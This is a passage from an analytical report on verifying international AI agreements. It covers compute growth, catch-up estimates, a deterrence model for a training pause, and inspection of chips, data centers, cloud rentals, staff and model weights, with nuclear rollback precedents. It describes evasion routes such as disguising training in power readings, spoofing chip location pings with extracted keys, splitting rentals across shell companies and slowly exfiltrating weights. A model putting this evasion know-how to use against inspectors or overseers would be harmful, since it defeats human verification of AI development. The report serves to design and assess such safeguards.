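Over the same period, frontier training runs will grow about fivefold a year if the current trend continues. If a frontier run is also 30 times too large for these chips today, it will be 150 times too large in a year and 750 times in two. When the actor reaches its fixed threshold, it will have about 1/4,400 of the compute needed for a frontier run. Better methods don't narrow this gap, because the leaders use them too.

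Fivefold annual growth may not last. Part of it comes from training runs getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the practical limit of nine months by about 2027. Growth would then fall to about 3.6-fold. But Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists compute spending as growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before. Together these imply 4.5- to sixfold growth, though the spending also pays for serving customers. Even at 3.6-fold growth, the frozen stock would be almost 390 times too small after two years.

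The other rate, at which the compute requirement falls, is much less certain.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | Time to close a 30-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, with data and model size held fixed | 1.6-fold | 7.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), initial training only | 3-fold | 3.1 years |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10-fold (range 2–50) | 1.5 years (0.9–4.9) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 20-fold (range 2–200) | 1.1 years (0.6–4.9) |

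These estimates measure different things. Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* leaves out gains from better data, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes as a major source of improvement. The highest estimate, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is designed to measure how quickly followers catch up, which is what an analyst of latent capability needs. For each of a series of benchmark scores, the paper tracks the smallest training run that had reached that score by a given date. The compute required fell 16-fold a year at the median score and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Followers benefit from distillation and from knowing which methods worked, so their compute requirements fall faster than the leaders' do.

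The method is fragile, as critics pointed out in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Depending on the benchmark score, the estimated fall in required compute ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold per year. Newer models may be better prepared for the benchmarks, and some need less training compute because they use more compute for each answer. Yet one of these critics predicted that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model of September 2025 would fall about 13-fold in a year. Similarly, Meta says its new methods match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute, according to Fortune (2026). However, Llama 4 Maverick was a disappointing model, which makes it an easy baseline.

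A more basic dispute is whether a frozen stock would get these gains at all. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared how much compute small models needed when trained with old and new methods. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP, they attributed 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. The other innovations they tested together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

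If they are right, much of the progress that other researchers measured came from applying a few old ideas to ever larger runs. An actor whose runs stay the same size would miss that part of the progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same point about a world in which compute stops growing. Large developers would also benefit more from these ideas than small ones, which would widen the gap between small developers and the moving threshold.

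The evidence for this is still thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of 100,000. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimated a four- to eightfold yearly gain, had too little data to check whether the gain depends on scale. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily. Better data and distillation can both help an actor of any size. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

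An analyst can deal with this by asking whether the actor can copy from stronger models. If it can, a tenfold yearly fall is a reasonable central assumption. If it cannot, threefold is safer, and 1.6-fold is possible. At 1.6-fold, the middle power would wait 43 months before starting its final run, and its slow case would rise from 30 months to 55.

### Why the response window shrinks during a pause

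In a treaty pause, the frontier stops advancing while chips accumulate. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how this changes the time countries have to respond to cheating. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning what the leader has already discovered.

Measure the gap in months of progress, so that it starts at 6 and a follower keeping pace moves at a speed of 1. Suppose a fifth of that speed (0.2) comes from its own research and four fifths (0.8) from copying. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, in this case 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 13 percent. If the leader stops, the follower at first closes the gap at full speed, but it has less and less left to copy, and near the end it depends almost entirely on its own research. The formula for the catch-up time is

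T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the initial ratio of copying to own research. With u = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 and δ = 0.133, T is about 12 months. A follower that relied only on its own research would need just 6, since its speed would not drop. Scher and colleagues' estimate that a Chinese company would catch up within six months of an American pause therefore fits a follower that copies little. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, they would need longer.

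The next step is to let compute grow. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, even during the pause. With square-root returns, the speed of the follower's own research doubles every year, from 0.2 to 0.4 after one year and 0.8 after two. At these speeds, the formula gives a shorter catch-up time of 8.2 months after one year and 5.2 after two. Gan's full version, which also lets research speed up as models improve, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same over those two years.

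The last step is to ask how much monitoring would deter the follower from secretly resuming development. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for a breakout that nobody answers in time and 1.0 for an open race, which is what follows if the other side catches the breakout in time. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay as long as

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p), or p ≥ 0.32.

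Inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of detecting a violation, but they have less and less time to reach it, so they have to find violations at a faster monthly rate. Above a rate of 0.056 a month, both countries would rather race openly than pay for the monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Detection rate needed per month | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
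| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The two limits meet at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could never begin if it cost twice as much. If the leader needed one month to restart its own program after an alarm, the limits would meet at month 14.8 instead.

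Deterrence in this sense is weak protection, because a follower that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take a detection rate of 0.19 a month, about three and a half times the highest rate the two countries would pay for.

Nearly all the inputs are assumptions. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much the follower relies on copying. The value used, 81 percent in the full model, is the one that makes the lag and the catch-up time consistent with each other. Gan chose the growth of compute, the returns to research, the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false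 alarm.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months rather than six. At that rate, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of 7.1 months after two years instead of 5.2, so the agreement would last longer. The definition of success matters even more. Gan treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the frozen frontier. If success instead meant being the first country to build AI that surpasses top experts in every field, a follower's breakout would fail in Gan's example, because the leader would resume on schedule after 36 months and get there first, in month 39.6.

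The general result, that the window shrinks while compute grows, does not depend on the exact numbers. The problem is also worse when rivals are close. A follower that is six months behind, but has as much compute as the leader and no need to copy, would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and at Gan's baseline cost the two countries would never sign an agreement.

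## Monitoring each kind of latent capability

Gan's model assigns detection a single monthly probability, but in practice the chance of noticing a breakout depends on which input the actor uses. New chips come from known factories, whereas someone can copy a weights file without leaving a visible trace.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. Inspectors would therefore have to track new chips, stop monitored data centers from doing forbidden work, and find existing chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, most of which concentrate on monitored data centers and pay less attention to new and undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. They assess only technical feasibility,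 not law, cost or how governments would respond to a violation.

### New chips

New chips are the easiest input to watch because so few companies can make them. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic dies, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and testing to a data center. Only a few companies and governments would have to agree to this, though China would have to be one of them because Huawei's chips are now a large part of China's supply. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would work even against small violations, since governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspectors. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now.

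No government tracks chips this closely today. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at each step. American officials rely on license data, tips and occasional checks on foreign buyers. When these miss a diversion, the first sign is often a gap between sales records and the chips on site, such as the roughly 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia could not find.

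Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined five ways to check where an exported chip is. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise. Only physical inspections and ping-based location checks met the team's standards for accuracy, security and repeated use. The team then simulated more than 10 million combinations of costs and smuggling patterns, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise still considers inspections useful for following up a suspicious ping.

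A ping measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most 1,000 km away and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. However, the chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can make another machine answer in the chip's place. A slow or missing answer doesn't prove where the chip is, but inspectors can use it to decide where to look.

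The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require such checks on exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said the representatives never put this in writing.

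The bill may end up weaker than the technology allows. As drafted, it would allow inspections or company attestations instead of pings. The blogger Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March requires only "periodic" audits and gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. An owner who knows when an audit will happen can bring chips back to be counted, which is why nuclear inspectors also visit at short notice.

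### Declared data centers

Anyone with satellite images can monitor large data centers without the owners' consent. Epoch AI identifies them by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and dates their construction from the first land clearing to the finished roofs. In late November 2026, its public list covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. The site with the most computing power, Colossus 2, had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips, enough for 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers.

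Inspectors could enter a site, count its chips and install cameras if the owner and the host state consent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that this could begin immediately. To find out what the chips are doing, they propose compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of all the work its chips have done. Inspectors repeat a sample of that work in a separate data center that both sides trust, and check that the results match. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run.

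The accounts have to be more complete when the limit is low. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100e provide 216 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours,

or 0.3 percent of the total. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for 99.7 percent of its computing time. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, 97 percent would do. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the whole site more than nine months, so counting the chips would be enough to rule it out within the 90 days.

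*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what large data centers do. Chips could keep secure records of their own activity, network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure physical signals such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they warn that violators could probably get around the chip-based and external devices until researchers have done much more work. Monitoring could also leak trade secrets or concentrate power in inspectors' hands.

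Power sensors could help detect when a data centre is training AI models. In training, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again, roughly once a second. This produces a regular rhythm in the site's power use that serving customers does not. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of power readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise it tested varied the amount of work in each step, but 87 percent of runs were still detected over a full day. In small experiments, this disguise also meant that training needed roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result. However, all the power readings came from a simulation.

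*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses real measurements, but from a single chip. The monitor learned what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would give about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at the same time. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the permitted work, the monitor can also miss later training, with no sign that it has failed.

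Network taps are at an earlier stage of development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record everything entering or leaving a cluster that serves a language model. The device could detect the results of secret work leaving the cluster, but not the work itself. Inspectors would still have to make sure the site had no hidden transmitter.

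Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting connections instead of monitoring them. The chips in a group of 128 could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry text to users but not the data exchanged in a large training run. Like the firmware that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, this would separate hardware for serving customers from hardware for training.

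| Tool | Whose consent it needs | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nobody's | In use |
| Tracking of chip production | A few manufacturers and their governments | Possible now, but no treaty requires it |
| Counting chips on site | Owner and host state | Possible now |
| Ping-based location checks | Chipmaker, or a government that makes them a condition of export | Technically feasible, not yet required |
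| Customer checks | Cloud company, or a government that requires them | In use, but incomplete |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | The person; interviews also need the host state | Could start soon |
| Secure records kept by chips | Chipmaker and owner | Basic security features exist; versions that could withstand a state need research |
| Power and current sensors | Owner and host state | Laboratory tests and simulations |
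| Network taps | Owner and host state | Research designs |
| Rerunning declared work | Owner, plus a data center both sides trust | Research |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimated that serious effort could make it possible, within a few years, to verify what data centers do. This would require special monitoring hardware and a data center trusted by both sides. In 2026, IFP was still recommending that the US government and industry build a fully verifiable data center and set up research programs. Scher and Thiergart think greater physical access can often replace missing technology in the meantime. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten propose cutting the power to any site that inspectors cannot verify. This would prevent forbidden training but also stop every legitimate use of the site.

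### Hidden data centers

A data center becomes harder to recognize as it shrinks, mainly because its cooling equipment starts to look ordinary. At 10,000 H100e, a site uses about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers, although the computers fit into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on a fairly small building stands out. At 1,000 H100e, the site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. At 100 H100e, everything fits into a 12-meter shipping container.

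Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100e, even if nobody is hiding the site. That figure comes from a single image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognized every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or the methods of intelligence agencies, might find smaller sites.

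In another respect, the 10-megawatt figure may be too optimistic, because recognizing a data center in an image is easier than finding one in a large country. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news, permits or company documents before looking at images, and says it may miss obscure sites below 100 megawatts. At one kilowatt per H100e, a site just under that size could hold almost 100,000 H100e.

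Other methods can narrow the search but need more cooperation. Aircraft can take sharper pictures from better angles, if the state allows them into its airspace. Electricity companies can look for customers with a large, constant load, but smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and a secret site could generate its own power. Seismic and acoustic sensors might detect underground machinery, but only if someone already knows roughly where to put them.

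Another approach is to trace where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million "chips", though the unit is H100e. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of these, leaving about a million H100e in unknown locations. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

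Knowing who bought a chip does not reveal where it is. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15 percent of the total, or about 3 million H100e. Its coverage has improved quickly, and by late November the five largest sites on its list held 4.4 million H100e.

These methods are all less reliable when an owner actively hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The table shows what a site of each size could train in 90 days at 40 percent utilization, and which of the proposed treaty limits that would exceed.

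| Hidden site | Chance of detection | 90-day run | Limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | Very low even without concealment | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Monitoring at 10^22; ban at 10^23 on further training of existing models |
| 1,000 H100e | Low even without concealment | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Also the ban at 10^24 |
| 10,000 H100e | High without concealment, uncertain with it | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Also all limits at 10^25 |
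| 100,000 H100e | Very high without concealment, fairly high with it | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | The same; reaches 10^27 after about 290 days |

Satellites could therefore greatly help enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP but would be almost useless for enforcing one of 10^24. To reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a violator needs about 3,200 H100e, or roughly 3 megawatts, which is the size of the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed. A hidden site of 10,000 H100e would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, about the time within which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of plutonium metal.

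Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a method stops working its enforcement breaking point. Better training methods bring that point closer every year. A dangerous capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today needs about 30 times more compute than a hidden site of 10,000 H100e could supply in 90 days. The gap is the same as in the earlier example of a frozen stock of chips, so the capability would come within the site's reach in about one and a half to three years.

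A state that wanted to hide 100,000 H100e would probably choose a disguised factory or an underground site over the seabed, which Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* Power and cooling would be manageable on the seabed, and satellites would probably not detect the warmer water. The main difficulty would be repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have a fault about every half hour, and many of these faults need someone to replug or clean a connection by hand. Laying the cables would also attract attention, because the world has only about 60 cable ships and most broadcast their positions.

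A violator could also avoid large sites by linking many small ones over the internet. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues requires owners to register clusters above 16 H100e. But *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that thousands of smaller clusters could together train a frontier-scale model. MIRI now proposes to also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory. In its simulations, this nearly doubles the cost of cheating and forces the violator to use five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit each of these tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI thinks someone would very probably reveal the operation. The simulations extrapolate from much smaller experiments, so the exact figures are uncertain.

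Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because hidden sites are so hard to find. If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory, the only hidden chips would be those made before the agreement, which would gradually wear out. Starting early is valuable because every year without tracking adds millions of chips that inspectors would have to find later.

### Rented computing power

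Chip tracking does not reveal who is using a chip. Epoch AI lists a 473-megawatt campus in Johor, Malaysia, as one of the five largest known data centers by power. A ping from a chip there would show the correct location even if the customer was training a model from Beijing. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it.

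Only the cloud company, and sometimes the building's owner, can see cloud access directly. The company knows who pays, how many chips each customer has and, usually, how hard those chips are working. It can share this information without the customer's consent but, as ChinaTalk found, may refuse to. Governments can require it to do so. Two of the eight treaty proposals include customer checks, and the American rule of November 2026 makes data centers identify some of their users. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that intelligence agencies could also look for chip rentals in financial records.

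A developer could rent chips through several shell companies and stay below the reporting threshold with each one, and checking customers' names would not reveal this. A genuine customer could also rent chips to serve a chatbot and later use them for training. In both cases the cloud company's records would look normal, and the first public sign might be the finished model. Cloud companies could reduce this risk by checking who ultimately owns each customer and watching for sudden changes in how it uses the chips. These checks would need no new hardware, but every host country would have to require them, since customers can move to the country with the weakest rules.

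### Staff and research

AI research leaves fewer physical traces than a nuclear program. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had used less than 8 H100e of computing power to develop about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find all clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wanted to reach the frontier would eventually need a bigger, more visible cluster.

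The people are easier to identify. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers and engineers matter to frontier development, though broader definitions include tens of millions. Outsiders can follow their publications and job changes without anyone's consent. A sudden silence from a group of well-known researchers could be a warning sign, but companies already keep much of their work secret for commercial reasons.

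Scher lists 28 ways to check or enforce compliance with limits on AI research, many of which have precedents. American regulators have stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. The treaty also allows short-notice inspections anywhere in a member state, which that state cannot refuse, but no government has ever requested one. AI programs could search a developer's code for forbidden research without showing the rest to inspectors, if both sides trusted the program. Monitoring researchers' computers would be much more intrusive.

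Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about a secret project because they can reveal what sensors can't detect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar program for AI, with asylum for informants and their families.

The chance that someone talks depends strongly on the size of the project. Suppose each member of staff has a 0.2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. For a project with 1,000 people, the chance of at least one report is

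1 − 0.998^1,000 ≈ 86%.

For a project with 50 people, it is about 10 percent. A government that selects loyal staff and punishes their families could reduce both figures. AI models that do researchers' work also make secrecy easier, because a project then needs fewer people and nobody can count on a model to report its owner. Scher notes that people may have fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems closely than to monitoring staff, but inspectors would first have to find the copies of the models.

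If monitoring of staff fails, outsiders may not detect a secret project until it needs a large cluster or releases a model. Legal bans would still have some effect. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most companies and investors obey the law. He calls this figure speculative, and it has little bearing on a government that has decided to cheat.

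### Weights, and what nuclear inspectors can count

Nuclear safeguards work largely by accounting. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the material they measure, and a shortfall may mean that someone has diverted some. This is possible because nobody can copy plutonium. Safeguards are also easier because separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium have few civilian uses. A state therefore has to explain why it holds them, and inspectors can seal a container that nobody needs to open for months.

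Chips can also be counted, but they have many civilian uses and earn money only while running, so sealing them would make them worthless to their owners. Inspectors therefore have to check what the chips are doing as well as how many there are, and the tools for checking what they are doing are mostly still in development.

Weights cannot be accounted for even in this limited way. After a developer publishes a file, inspectors have no fixed inventory of copies to check and no list of holders to compare with their findings. A hosting site can count downloads, but not the copies people pass on afterwards. Holders' consent to inspection would not help, because no one knows who all the holders are.

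Inspectors could still look for the chips that run a model. MIRI's proposed memory limit of 1,280 GB would happen to help, because Kimi K3 takes up 1,561 GB. Any cluster that could hold the whole model in fast memory would have to register, including the groups of 16 H200s or 32 H20s that would have escaped the original rule. But 20 H100s would fit in a small room, so the rule would work only if inspectors had tracked the chips from the factory. Many smaller open-weight models would remain below the limit.

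Unpublished weights are easier to monitor because a careful developer keeps them in only a few places. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping them inside a closely monitored data center and controlling everything that leaves it. Suppose a data center sends text to 10,000 users at 50 tokens per second each. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 2 megabytes per second. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1 percent of this traffic would need about two and a half years to extract a file the size of Kimi K3.

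These controls depend on the developer's consent and competence, and they don't stop an employee from carrying a storage drive out of the building. If they fail, the developer may learn of the theft only when someone else starts using the model.

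## Reducing latent capability once it exists

Rollback lengthens the breakout time of an actor that already has most of what it needs. Governments have tried it with nuclear programs for decades, by agreement and by force. Outsiders have removed material and machines, but skills and documents have usually remained.

### How Iran's breakout time grew and shrank again

Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium. It also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

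A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges did about 0.9 units a year. The remaining machines would have needed

5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 years.

The deal had to limit the stockpile of enriched uranium as well as the centrifuges, because producing low-enriched uranium takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Similarly, taking chips from an AI developer achieves less if the developer can start from a strong model that someone else has published.

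Most of Iran's steps were easy to reverse. It stored the removed centrifuges under IAEA seals instead of destroying them. The United States left the deal in May 2018, a little over two years after it took effect, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. It installed faster centrifuges and, from 2021, enriched uranium to 60 percent. By early 2023, a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could produce one bomb's worth of material in about 12 days. A new agreement could have removed the uranium and the machines, but Iranian engineers would still have known how to build the faster ones.

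Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's 60 percent uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from June 13, the day the war began. That amount contains

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.

In September 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still could not establish how much of Iran's uranium stockpile remained, in what form or where (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). Inspectors have had no access to the key sites since the 2025 war, and a second war, which began on February 28, 2026, damaged nuclear facilities again (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In June 2026 the agency's head said that inspections would resume under an interim agreement between Washington and Tehran (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran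 Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). By mid-November the agency had not visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared a day before the 2025 war, or confirmed the plant's exact location (i24NEWS, *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant*, 2026).

The Pentagon estimated in July 2025 that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back one to two years, while a leaked early assessment by its own intelligence agency had said a few months. Nobody outside Iran can determine the actual delay without inspections. The strikes probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, but they also made it much harder to measure, so other governments are less able to tell how long they have to respond.

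### What remained in South Africa, Libya and Iraq

South Africa is the only state to have built nuclear weapons itself and then given them up. It dismantled six bombs before joining the NPT in 1991, but kept the highly enriched uranium, reportedly about 220 kg, under safeguards. Some of the skills also remained. In the early 2000s, a South African engineering firm built piping for a centrifuge plant that the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was selling to Libya. One of the men convicted over the deal had earlier supplied South Africa's enrichment program.

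Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program in December 2003. It had bought nearly everything from A. Q. Khan's network and mastered little of it, so removing the equipment removed most of the capability. In January 2004 American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and parts to Tennessee, and a ship later collected far more. Electronic copies of bomb designs were harder to remove, and they are the closest nuclear precedent for leaked model weights. Swiss investigators found copies on computers belonging to members of Khan's network, and the Swiss government had the files destroyed, but nobody could rule out other copies.

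In Iraq, inspectors removed the bomb-usable material after the 1991 Gulf War and demolished the main weapons buildings, but the scientists stayed in the country. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge program, buried documents and centrifuge parts in his garden, where they remained until 2003. Yet the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for weapons after the American invasion, concluded that the country's ability to restart its nuclear weapons program had decayed steadily since 1991. The individual experts had forgotten little, but they no longer had a working team, a budget or a plant.

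The Soviet collapse posed the opposite problem, because thousands of weapons scientists still had their skills but no reliable wage. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. Other programs followed. Their effect is hard to measure, since few scientists are known to have gone to work for hostile states, and most might have stayed anyway. In a survey of 602 Russian scientists, Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber found that about a fifth would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and that those with Western grants were less willing. But the money often went to people without weapons experience. In 2007 American government auditors found that more than half of the scientists in a sample of US Department of Energy projects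 had not claimed any.

### Moving, switching off and destroying chips

Chips moved to a monitored site still run as fast as before, but other governments get more warning for as long as the inspectors can stay. From 1994 to 2002, North Korea kept some 8,000 spent nuclear fuel rods under IAEA seal. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and said within a year that it had extracted the plutonium from them.

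Switching chips off adds little delay, since an owner who keeps the chips, building and power supply could restart them within days or weeks. Removing the network equipment and storing it in another country would probably add months, because the owner would have to replace it before using the chips for a large training run.

Destroying chips is harder to reverse but very expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. At that price, the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 20 million H100s, would have been worth about $630 billion. Their true value was lower because many were older or cheaper per operation. Any government that ordered their destruction would still face large compensation claims.

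Governments could also stop supplying new chips and wait for the existing ones to fail. In the Llama 3 run on 16,384 H100s, Meta blamed 220 interruptions in 54 days on faulty chips or faulty chip memory. If each of these had been a permanent loss, the yearly failure rate would have been

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%.

At that rate, 75 percent of a stock would still work after three years, 62 percent after five and 39 percent after ten. The real loss could be smaller, because technicians can repair some faults, or larger, because old chips may fail more often and the owner may run out of spare parts.

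Other estimates of a chip's life are shorter. In MIRI's commentary on its draft treaty (If Anyone Builds It, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*), AI chips last "typically only a few years", and cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six. These figures partly reflect when a chip stops being worth the electricity it uses. An actor that cannot buy better chips will keep using its old ones, so an analyst should use the physical failure rate for a sanctioned state and the commercial lifespan for a company that can buy replacements.

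Chip ageing alone doesn't move an actor away from a fixed capability threshold. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, an actor that loses 9 percent of its chips in a year still ends up with 2.7 times as much compute relative to the amount needed (3 × 0.91). Two thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel out the improvement in methods. Waiting for chips to wear out therefore works only if something also slows research.

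Controls on chip factories last longer. MIRI proposes a presumption of approval for chip sales between treaty members, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, because a country could join, build up its factories and then withdraw. China's progress gives some idea of how long replacing lost equipment would take. Reuters reported that former ASML engineers there had completed a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-printing machine in 2025, several years into the effort, and that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028. Countries that had dismantled such machines might rebuild them faster if the engineers were still available.

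### Ending rentals and redirecting staff

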